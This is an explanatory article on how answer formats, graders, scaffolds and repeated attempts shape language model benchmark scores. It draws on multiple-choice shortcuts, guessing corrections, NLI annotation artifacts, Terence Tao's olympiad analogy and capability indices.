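# How answer formats and scaffolding affect language model benchmark scores

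## What goes into a benchmark score

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers measure what a model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with rules for marking the results. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, customers compare them when choosing one, and public institutes use them to assess what a model might help people do.

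A benchmark score depends on the whole run, which consists of a model, a task, an answer format, the software around the model, limits on text and attempts, and a grader. Changing any one of these can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between a good model and a poor one.

### Where each part enters

GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, is a simple example. The evaluator's software puts each problem into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model writes out its working and then a number. If the text runs past a preset length, the software cuts it off. The software then looks for the final number in the text and compares it with the answer key.

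In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed one of these steps at a time while keeping the same small open model, Qwen3-8B, and the same 1,319 questions. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per answer, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. The lowest score is obviously wrong, but 51.55% could pass for the true score of a mediocre model, even though the software had cut off 59.2% of the answers at that limit.

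The grader can distort scores just as much. Verma scored the same set of answers with three rules for finding the final number. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37%. Looking for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

Prompts also affect scores, though how much depends on the model. Evaluators often put a few worked examples before the question. When Verma reordered five such examples, Qwen3-8B's score on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. *Why Benchmarking Is Hard* (2025), from the independent benchmarking group Epoch AI, reports much less variation. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with a newer reasoning model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and got averages between 74% and 80%. The test has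 only 198 questions, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

A benchmark score can also depend on which company hosts the model. Many evaluators use open models through outside hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. In one case, the setting for how long the model should reason never reached the host, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

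### Answer formats, from closed to open

The answer space of a test is the set of responses that the test allows or that its grader could mark as correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether $R \in A_Q$, where $R$ is a model's response to a question $Q$ and $A_Q$ is the set of correct answers. The response can be any finite string of text. For most interesting questions nobody can list $A_Q$, because a right answer has many paraphrases and there may be several right answers.

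Multiple choice avoids this by showing the model one member of $A_Q$ along with some wrong options, called distractors. MMLU has four options per question and its successor MMLU-Pro has ten. The grader reads the letter the model writes, or compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. This makes grading trivial, but the model now has to distinguish a correct answer from the distractors instead of producing one.

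The next format is the short exact answer, such as a number, a name or a date. This is free response, meaning that the prompt lists no options. A program can grade the answer by comparing strings or checking that two mathematical expressions are equal. Where wording varies, evaluators increasingly use answer matching, in which a second model checks whether the response agrees with a reference answer. That works if the question has a single right answer, but Chandak and colleagues say it doesn't suit proofs, code or summaries. Closed-answer tests include multiple-choice tests and short-answer tests whose answers come from a set small enough to guess or search, such as the three-digit numbers.

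Countless different programs can solve the same coding problem. Graders used to compare a model's program with a reference program. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems, and graded each program by running it against unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its behaviour. SWE-bench Verified applies the same idea to 500 real bug reports from twelve Python projects. The model edits the project's files, and it passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other test breaks.

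Essays, reports and proofs in ordinary prose have no test suite, so a person or a model marks them, usually with a rubric that describes what a response must contain at each level. Human experts are slow and expensive, while a model can give the same response different marks on different readings. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of public AI institutes, recommends checking a model's marks against human marks on a representative sample.

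The most open format is a real task in working software. *AutomationBench* (2026) assigns business workflows, such as sending an email and updating a customer record. Its grader checks only the state of the apps afterwards and gives no credit for half-finished work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

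Essays, proofs, programs and workflows are open-ended tasks, with many acceptable results and no list of answers. Some of them can still be graded mechanically, so the order above does not run from easy to hard grading. Programs have a far larger answer space than trivia questions, but their grading is fully mechanical, and *AutomationBench* grades untidy office work by exact string matches. A mechanical grader checks only what its author thought of. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

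A verifier is any program, test suite, proof checker or model that checks whether a candidate answer is correct. It can serve as the grader after the run, or as part of the software that helps the model during the run.

### What a scaffold contains

That software is the scaffold, which includes everything around the model that shapes its work, such as prompts, tools, memory, retries and selection among attempts. Many authors call it a harness, but that word can also mean the program that runs the test and records the scores.

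A scaffold can be as small as a line of text. Epoch AI compared the prompts that popular evaluation libraries use for GPQA-Diamond. One ends with an instruction to think step by step, while another only has an instruction to give the letter of the answer.

The other extreme is an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's scaffold into six parts, all of which are involved in fixing a bug. An observation interface turns files and error messages into text for the model. A context manager decides what goes into the next prompt and what to summarise or leave out. The model proposes a step, such as editing a line, and an action interface carries it out. A store keeps the plan, the notes and earlier versions of the files. A verification layer runs the tests. A control loop feeds the results back,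 retries after a failure and decides when to stop. Some scaffolds repeat the entire process several times and pick one result by majority vote or with a verifier.

These parts can be elaborate or nearly absent. Among the scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent leaves most of the organising to the model, Agentless takes every bug through the same fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating, and OpenHands adds web browsing and an interactive Python session. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, object that agent scores are usually published under the model's name alone, even though someone makes all these choices for every score. According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold alone changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

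### Chance level and repeated attempts

The chance level of a test is the score that random answering would earn. It is 25% with four options and 10% with ten, and for a free response it is usually close to zero. As Epoch AI notes in explaining its index of model capabilities, a model far too weak for a test performs no better than this baseline, so 25% on a four-option test may mean no knowledge at all. (Some exams subtract an allowance for guessing.)

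A score near chance can also be a sign of a faulty run. Verma scored a larger Qwen model on MMLU in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.20% and 77.20%, but the fourth gave 21.10% because it read the probabilities of the answer letters at a point where the model's chat format did not reliably place the letter.

A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts, so it cannot fall as k grows. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* generated 200 programs per problem and estimated pass@k from the number that passed, using a formula that reduces random variation in the estimate. Anthropic's guide adds a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 98%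 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

Evaluators of agents mostly report an average pass rate, the fraction of attempts that succeeded. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, this figure can hide important details when reported alone. For example, two agents both average 50% if one always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest, while the other solves every task half the time. If a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the first agent still scores 50%, but the second scores about 99.9%.

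### One question in four set-ups

A hypothetical test has 100 questions like "Which three-digit number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, remainder 3 when divided by 11, and remainder 4 when divided by 13?" The answer to this one is 212. A hypothetical model taking the test does single divisions well and long searches badly.

| Set-up | What earns the mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, one attempt | choosing 212 from 212, 289, 303 and 355 | 91% |
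| Free response, one attempt | writing 212 | 20% |
| Free response, twenty attempts, best one kept | writing 212 at least once | 99% |
| Full written justification, one attempt | finding 212 and proving that no other three-digit number fits | 12% |

When the options are given, the model doesn't need to search for the answer. Each distractor meets two of the three conditions, so the model can rule it out with a few divisions. If the model does this correctly on 88 questions and guesses on the other 12, getting 3 of those right, it scores 91 out of 100.

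Without answer options, the model has to produce the number itself. It gets the number right one time in five on average, compared with one time in 900 for blind guessing.

The third score follows from the second. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, all twenty fail about 1.2% of the time. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the gain would normally be smaller.

In the last set-up, the model must also explain why 212 is the only solution. Any two solutions would differ by a multiple of 7, 11 and 13, and therefore of 1,001, but no two three-digit numbers are that far apart. The model gives a sound argument of this kind in 12 of the 20 cases where it finds 212.

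All four figures are accurate. The 99% fairly describes what a user could get, because anyone can check a candidate with three divisions and discard the wrong ones. If the question had asked for the year of an obscure treaty, a user with no reference book could not have told the right attempt from the other nineteen. Identifying it would have required the answer key, so the score would have described a result that no user could reproduce. The 20% looks low compared with what the model can do when the scaffold lets it run code, since a short loop over 900 numbers finds 212 every time.

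### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

A score overstates ability when the model had help during the run that the reader doesn't count as part of the ability. It understates ability when the model lacked something it would have in real use, or when the run went wrong. The same score can do either, depending on the claim it is used to support. In the example, 91% overstates how well the model finds such numbers, and 12% understates it.

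Both errors occur in practice. In an extreme case from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the scaffold made the decisions that mattered and the grader checked only the form of the output. Seven models submitted byte-identical results, and a fabricated set of records scored as high as the correct one. Anthropic's guide describes the opposite error, in which a task asks for a script without saying where to save it but the tests look in one particular place, so a working script can fail. The guide advises suspecting the task first when a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts.

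Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. With too little of it, some of the model's abilities stay hidden and its score can be too low. The score can also be too high if evaluators put too much of this effort into the questions that count towards it, because the set-up becomes fitted to those questions. The NAAIMES guide therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another.

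People who work with benchmarks disagree about whether overrating or underrating models is the bigger problem. Some think closed answers and scaffolds inflate scores, so that published results overstate how well models do on open-ended work. Others think closed-answer tests allow shortcuts but track real ability closely enough to be a convenient proxy for it. A third group thinks underrating is the bigger danger, because evaluators who test models without good scaffolds never see what the models can do.

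## The case that closed answers and scaffolds inflate scores

People who think benchmark scores are inflated point out that users rarely give a language model four options to choose from. Users ask for an answer, a plan or a program, and the model has to produce it. A closed-answer test does part of this work for the model by listing the correct answer among the options. A scaffold can do another part by supplying an approach to the task that its author has already worked out. The published score then reflects people's work as well as the model's.

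### Producing an answer and picking one

Chandak and colleagues formally compare what the model receives in each answer format. In free response, it receives only the question $Q$ and has to produce a member of $A_Q$, the set of correct answers. In multiple choice, the input also contains one correct answer from $A_Q$ and the distractors. The model can succeed by using any difference between that answer and the distractors, including differences unrelated to the question.

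Chandak and colleagues argue that picking the correct option is easier than checking whether a given response is correct. They imagine a perfect solver for each task. A perfect checker could answer any multiple-choice question by checking every option. But a perfect picker relies on the guarantee that one option is right, so it can't judge a single response that may be wrong.

If a question has exactly one right answer, a perfect generator can also serve as a checker by producing the answer and comparing it with the one proposed. Using a checker as a generator takes much more work, because it means trying strings until the checker accepts one, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length.

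This order may not hold when a question has many right answers. If $S$ is the set of all possible responses, random guessing with a perfect checker takes $|S|/|A_Q|$ tries on average, so producing an answer gets easier as correct answers make up a larger share of $S$. For example, it is easy to produce two networks with different structures by drawing one with three links and one with four, but checking whether two large networks differ in structure can be hard. The formal argument is therefore strongest for questions with a single right answer. It also concerns perfect solvers, so it can't be used to measure how much the options help a particular model on a particular test.

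### What a model can do with the options

The most familiar technique is elimination. A model that has no information about a treaty may still rule out two of the four dates because one of the signatories didn't exist yet. This raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%.

Another is working backwards, which means testing each option against the question. Finding the integral of $xe^x$ normally takes integration by parts. But with the options $xe^x$, $(x-1)e^x$, $(x+1)e^x$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2e^x$, a student can differentiate each one, which is routine, and see that only the second gives $xe^x$.

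Answer options can also alert a model to its mistakes. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually begin a multiple-choice question by solving it without using the options. If their result is missing from the list, they try again or go through the options one at a time. For example, one MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when some nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, the open model Gemma3-27B-Instruct calculated only the gas's gain and answered 2.89 J/K. None of the ten options is 2.89, so a model that sees them has a reason to reconsider.

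Someone who knows no physics could pick the right answer from the same list, because zero is the only option without a unit. The other nine all end in J/K. In a biology question from the same test, the right option lists six parts of a cell while every other option lists three. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that picking the odd one out also worked on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA's makers then released a version with one right and one wrong option per question, so there is no odd one out. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model that could still usually pick the right option without seeing the question.

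### The correction for guessing

Human exams had this problem long before language models did. According to *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (1988), a teaching unit on exam scoring, test designers introduced a correction to bring multiple-choice scores down to the level of short-answer scores. It assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses at random. If a model knows a share $p$ of the answers and guesses among $k$ options on the rest, its expected score is

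$$S = p + \frac{1-p}{k}.$$

A model that knows 60% of the answers scores 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{kS - 1}{k - 1}.$$

This correction lowers the four-option score from 70% back to 60%. Exams usually apply it as a penalty of $1/(k-1)$ marks per wrong answer. With four options, the penalty is a third of a mark, because blind guessing produces about three wrong answers for every right one.

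If all guessing were blind, it would do little harm to comparisons between models. It would help weak models most. On questions with four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers would score 40%, while one that knows 90% would score 92.5%. But with $k$ options, guessing would multiply every gap between models by the same factor, $1 - 1/k$, so on average the models would stay in the same order.

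Guessing is seldom blind, though. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible". Consider a model that knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on each remaining question. It scores $0.40 + 0.60/2 = 70\%$, and the correction lowers this only to 60%, still above the 40% it knows. It also outranks a model that knows 50% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, which scores 62.5%, and the correction doesn't change that order.

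The correction can also subtract too much. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without guessing, and picks a tempting wrong option on the rest, scores 60%, but the correction lowers this to about 47%.

Item response theory, a statistical framework for analysing exams, can treat guessing separately for each question. It describes the probability of a right answer as a curve that rises with the test-taker's ability $\theta$. Each question has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which sets how steeply the curve rises. One version adds a guessing parameter $c$:

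$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

This has the same form as the guessing formula, with $c$ in place of $1/k$. Analysts estimate $c$ from the responses, so it can exceed $1/k$ on a question where even weak test-takers can rule out an option. But each question has one value of $c$ for all test-takers, so $c$ can't distinguish a model that is good at eliminating options from one that isn't.

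Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, omit the guessing parameter $c$ from the model they fit to MMLU results, so their curves fall towards zero for very weak language models even though blind guessing earns 25%. They do, however, limit their definition of ability to performance within a particular benchmark and evaluation protocol, and they found systematic shifts in ability between protocols.

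### Answering from half the input

Much of the current suspicion of closed-answer tests goes back to work on natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, which should be impossible without the premise.

In 2018 two groups trained systems to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple text classifier. It chose the right label 67% of the time on the SNLI dataset, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On the more varied MultiNLI dataset, it was right 52% to 54% of the time, compared with 35%.

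The clues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the sentences. Workers saw a photo caption and wrote one true, one possible and one false sentence about it. For a caption about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men, the true sentence was vague ("at least three people"), the possible one added a motive (providing for her family), and the false one contained "not". Length was also a clue, since half of the sentences with at least twelve tokens were possible ones. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample true sentence for a caption about dogs in a field described animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of a true sentence.

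Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions by whether the classifier had answered them correctly. The best of three full systems, which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the questions the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. Some of that drop was to be expected, because questions that a simple classifier gets wrong are likely to be harder.

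Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their system did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the datasets, and no better on the other four. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result from systems that could read both sentences, which was 80.6%.

A 2017 result that Poliak and colleagues cite was an even closer precursor of today's choice-only baselines. The task was to read a four-sentence story and choose between two endings. A classifier that used only the writing style of the endings, without the story, achieved the best result at the time.

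Later research found that models don't necessarily use a shortcut just because the data contains one. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this on examples that a hypothesis-only system had got right, with the premises rewritten so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis still used the premise, even when the hypothesis pointed strongly to the old label. People who believe scores are inflated can accept this result, because their complaint is that a score alone doesn't show whether the model used the shortcut.

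A test can also have shortcuts that these baselines miss. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) planted trivial patterns in SNLI that were detectable only from both sentences together. A system given both sentences could get a perfect score from the patterns, while the hypothesis-only systems failed. A choice-only score near chance is therefore weak evidence that a multiple-choice test is sound.

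Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 64% and 72% on SNLI, but 82% and 88% on examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4's examples apparently contained the same patterns as the crowd workers' examples, but more consistently. Multiple-choice tests could have a similar weakness, since test makers now often use models to write distractors. MMLU-Pro, for example, used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten.

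### Skill that developers can buy

The argument about scaffolds draws on a broader one that François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made in 2019. He argued that because skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. A program that stores every answer to a test, for example, gets full marks but can do nothing else. Skill gained this way hides how well a system copes with what is new to it, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC tests, still makes this argument.

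Chollet was writing before today's agents, but his argument also applies to their scaffolds. Suppose a developer runs an agent on a spreadsheet benchmark, reads through the failures, and adds an instruction for each one, such as a reminder to look for hidden columns or to convert dates before sorting. The score rises from 50% to 80%. The developer did all the learning. The model is unchanged, and the new instructions don't help it on a benchmark about legal contracts. The dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 test is largely about whether to count gains like these.

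### An olympiad under other rules

In July 2025, around the time OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the mathematician Terence Tao made a related argument on Mastodon. He warned against treating AI capability as a single quantity, because he thought it could vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help a tool receives and how people report the results.

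Tao used the olympiad as his example. Each country sends six high-school students and a team leader. On each of two days, the students get four and a half hours to solve three problems, with pen and paper and no communication. A gold medal in 2025 required 35 of 42 points, the equivalent of five perfect solutions out of six. Tao then imagined changes to these rules, each with a rough counterpart in AI testing. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes them in full.

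| Change to the olympiad | Counterpart in an AI test |
|---|---|
| Students get several days per problem | A higher limit on reasoning |
| The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form | A person translates the problems into a formal language |
| Students may use calculators, proof software, textbooks and the internet | Tools and search |
| All six work on the same problem and share their progress | Several copies of a model working together |
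| The leader suggests approaches and steers students away from dead ends | Task-specific prompts, or human help during the run |
| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Selection among many attempts |
| The leader withdraws the team if no solution is good enough | Developers don't publish failed runs |

The students still write the solutions in every version, but Tao thought that students who don't always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these versions.

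Choosing among several attempts can raise a score substantially. If each of six students has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them solves it 88% of the time, so a leader who can recognise a correct proof raises the team's chance of success from 30% to 88%. Withdrawing after a poor result doesn't raise anyone's score, but it changes which results the public hears about. If ten teams each have a 20% chance of gold and only the winners report their results, the public hears of two golds on average and no failures.

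Tao said he was not commenting on any particular result and would not discuss self-reported results unless the developers had disclosed their methods beforehand. The mathematician Emily Riehl was more direct. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, she wrote that models often generate several solutions and choose the strongest, and that human contestants would probably score higher too if the rules let them do the same. She also quoted the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said his organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing used or whether humans were involved.

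### Are the extra resources part of the system?

Mowshowitz accepted that Tao's objections were valid but thought they mattered mainly for comparing one model with another. He argued that it would be fair for OpenAI to have many copies of its model think in parallel, because AI systems can do the same in the real world. Anyone willing to pay can run several copies of a model, which isn't possible with a student. He added that even with most of Tao's changes, 99.99% of high-school students would almost always still score zero.

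This is a good reply where the resources come with the system. If a company sells an agent with built-in retries and a checker, a score for the whole package measures what customers will get. The reply is weaker where people give the system extra help for a particular test. A few weeks before the olympiad, Joseph Myers suggested a way to separate the two cases, in a discussion among users of the proof checker Lean (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2025). If an AI makes many attempts at a problem, he wrote, the AI should decide which ones the markers see, within human-like limits on length, and humans should not pick the best of 100. By this rule, choosing among six solutions is part of the system's ability if the system does it, but a team leader who makes the choice is giving outside help.

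Hints are harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which announced its own gold-medal score soon after OpenAI, gave its model general advice on approaching olympiad problems and good solutions to earlier ones. Mowshowitz pointed out that human contestants get far more preparation than that, so banning such help would hold the model to a stricter standard than the students. Chollet's argument still applies, because advice on olympiad problems is of little use for other tasks, such as accounting.

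Tao himself has not used the argument to dismiss AI. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes artificial general cleverness as a more honest label* reports that in December 2025 he suggested the term "artificial general cleverness" for solving complex problems by partly improvised means, which may include raw computing power. He didn't regard this as true intelligence, but he thought it could succeed at many tasks, especially when strict checks filter out the errors. *Terence Tao*, a post on OpenAI's forum (Nicholson, 2026), reports that by March 2026 Tao considered current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics.

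## The case that closed-answer tests are good enough

Multiple-choice tests can still be worth using even if these complaints about them are right. People mostly use benchmark scores to compare models with each other or with last year's models. A test that mismeasures the level of ability is good enough for that purpose if it ranks models correctly and costs little enough to run on every new one.

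### What it costs to grade an open answer

A program can grade a letter or a number instantly, and it gives the same answer the same mark every time. Multiple choice can also make a test faster to run. *EQUATOR* (2025), a paper on open-ended testing, summarises a 2024 experiment by Ziyin Zhang and others in which the open model Qwen1.5-32B took seven hours to answer GSM8K in its original form, but only 13 minutes to answer a version with four options per question. The second version was faster because the software only compared the probabilities of the options, so the model skipped the working. Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, so much of this time saving has gone, but closed answers are still faster to grade.

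Without a closed answer, people or other models have to do the marking. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) notes that marking open questions can be difficult and subjective even for people. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes one open-ended evaluation that went smoothly, the 2025 olympiad, where official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. But the olympiad had spent decades refining its marking, and few tasks have a similarly developed process.

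Model judges are faster, but they have biases. Position bias is a preference for a response because of where it appears. If a judge picks the first of two equally good reports 60% of the time, a developer who always puts its own model's report first will win 60% of comparisons with an equal rival. Evaluators can correct for this by running every comparison in both orders. Verbosity bias, a preference for longer responses, is harder to remove because changing the order doesn't change a response's length. According to *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), strong models agree well with human preferences in some settings, but they may also favour certain styles or model families. A judge that favours its own family is a serious problem when the aim is to rank models.

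Closed answers can be scored without a human or model judge. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks in several formats without such a judge. Running OpenAI's models cost $2,146.51, and running the open models took the equivalent of almost five years on a single graphics chip.

### Wrong levels, right order

The argument from ranking takes a line of algebra. Let a model $m$ with ability $\theta_m$ have the score

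$$S_m = g(\theta_m) + e_m,$$

where $g$ is an increasing function that applies to all models and $e_m$ is an error peculiar to one model. The function $g$ covers everything that helps or hurts models of equal ability equally, such as blind guessing. It can distort the level badly without changing the order. If A is better than B, B overtakes A only when $e_B - e_A$ is larger than $g(\theta_A) - g(\theta_B)$, the gap between them.

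Unusual skill at using the options causes an error of this kind. In the earlier example, a model that knew 40% of the answers outscored one that knew 50%. Blind guessing would have left the first model 7.5 points behind, but ruling out options earned it 15 points more. The defence therefore depends on how large these model-specific errors are compared with the gaps between models.

Zhang's experiment supported the case for closed-answer tests. According to *EQUATOR*'s summary, changing the distractors affected scores much less than changing the model did, and multiple-choice scores correlated strongly with open-generation scores regardless of the number of options.

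Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice was still a good proxy in 2025, but only when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options and then replied with a single letter. Reasoning models can't take the test this way because they start reasoning again once the options appear. The finding is therefore of limited help with today's leading models.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, got a less favourable result with nine models and four datasets in Chinese and English. The models' multiple-choice answers correlated only weakly with their long answers to the same questions. The two formats could still rank models similarly, because disagreements on single questions can cancel out over a whole test.

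The most direct evidence against stable rankings comes from models that read images as well as text. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) gave seven such models the same questions in 48 formats, which differed only in how they labelled and separated the options, for example "A." or "(a)". On one dataset, a change of format moved LLaVA-OV from second-last to first, with a difference of nearly 50 percentage points.

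Their results for pairs of related models on another dataset show how much the size of the gap matters.

| Pair of models | Average scores | Formats in which the better model led |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B and 7B | 80.5% and 77.4% | 41 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2, mini and nano | 70.1% and 59.7% | 48 of 48 |
| Gemma-3, 27B and 4B | 45.1% and 34.4% | 48 of 48 |

A ten-point lead survived every format, while a three-point lead did not.

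### One number for many tests

If different tests put models in roughly the same order, a single number per model should predict most of its scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They use an item response curve without the guessing parameter, and apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

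$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $C_m$ is the model's capability, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the benchmark's difficulty and discrimination. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The computer looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores. This puts all models on one scale, even those that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

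On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. The capability numbers also predicted the time horizons used by the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, the $R^2$ was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

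Other data give similar results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fitted one capability number per model to 40 sets of results, ranging from MMLU to agent tests. The median correlation between actual and fitted scores was 0.88. *Messier* (2026) ranked models using only agent benchmarks, with each model's best scaffold on each benchmark. Its ranking of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's. If scores are roughly normally distributed, that correlation means the two rankings order about 18% of model pairs differently.

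These correlations are good evidence for comparisons between models that are far apart, but weaker evidence for comparisons between close rivals. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate when the sample runs from old models to new ones. In Ho and colleagues' results, Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 were 1.25 units apart, but the top ten models were all within about 0.2 units. The index also uses coding, agent and writing benchmarks, not just closed-answer tests, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

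Which model ranks first can also depend on the subject. Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software tests alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Guessing is easier to deal with. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) keeps the guessing parameter and fixes it at $1/k$ for questions with $k$ options and at zero for free-response questions.

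### When multiple choice understates ability

Multiple choice can also make models look worse than they are. A correct reply can be marked wrong because the scoring software can't read it. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports the share of replies its software could read for each model and prompt format. The share was usually close to 100%, but in one case it was only 75.3%. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong would cap that model's score at 75.3%, even if all its replies were correct. Verma's 21.10% for a model that otherwise scored above 75% was the same kind of error.

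Option order also matters, because many models favour certain positions. A model that slightly prefers the correct option, C, may still write A because it favours the first position. Evaluators can reduce this effect by rotating the options, as Rosenthal and colleagues did.

Rotation didn't remove the effect of punctuation, which Rosenthal and colleagues traced partly to how models split text into tokens. If a prompt labels an option "(A)", some models combine "(A" into a single token, so the label has no separate token for the letter A, although they have to write A as the answer. Accuracy often fell in these formats. Gemma-3 always kept the letter separate, and its scores varied least.

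Evaluators can fix such faults once they notice them. Until then, the faults weaken the argument from ranking, because they affect some models much more than others.

### Answers that are hard to guess

A short answer can still be guessed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) found that 24% of 7,399 competition problems from the MATH benchmark had a small whole number as the answer. It put the chance of guessing one of these at 4.76%, or one in 21.

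FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems from over 60 mathematicians, tries to prevent lucky guesses. The answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects such as matrices, and the chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics must be below 1% (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Reviewers check each problem for shortcuts, and a program checks each answer. A contributor to Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the answer had to be one exact number of about 20 digits or more.

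*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 questions across more than a hundred subjects. It reports that 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest ask for a short exact answer. Blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions would therefore earn, on average, at most 4.8% of the total marks. The organisers encouraged question writers to change any question that a model answered correctly through faulty reasoning, for example by adding options.

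Phan and colleagues also tried every question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse than chance on average. About 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. This filter helps explain why GPT-4o scored only 2.7% at launch, less than random guessing could earn. They warn against reading much into small differences between scores near zero.

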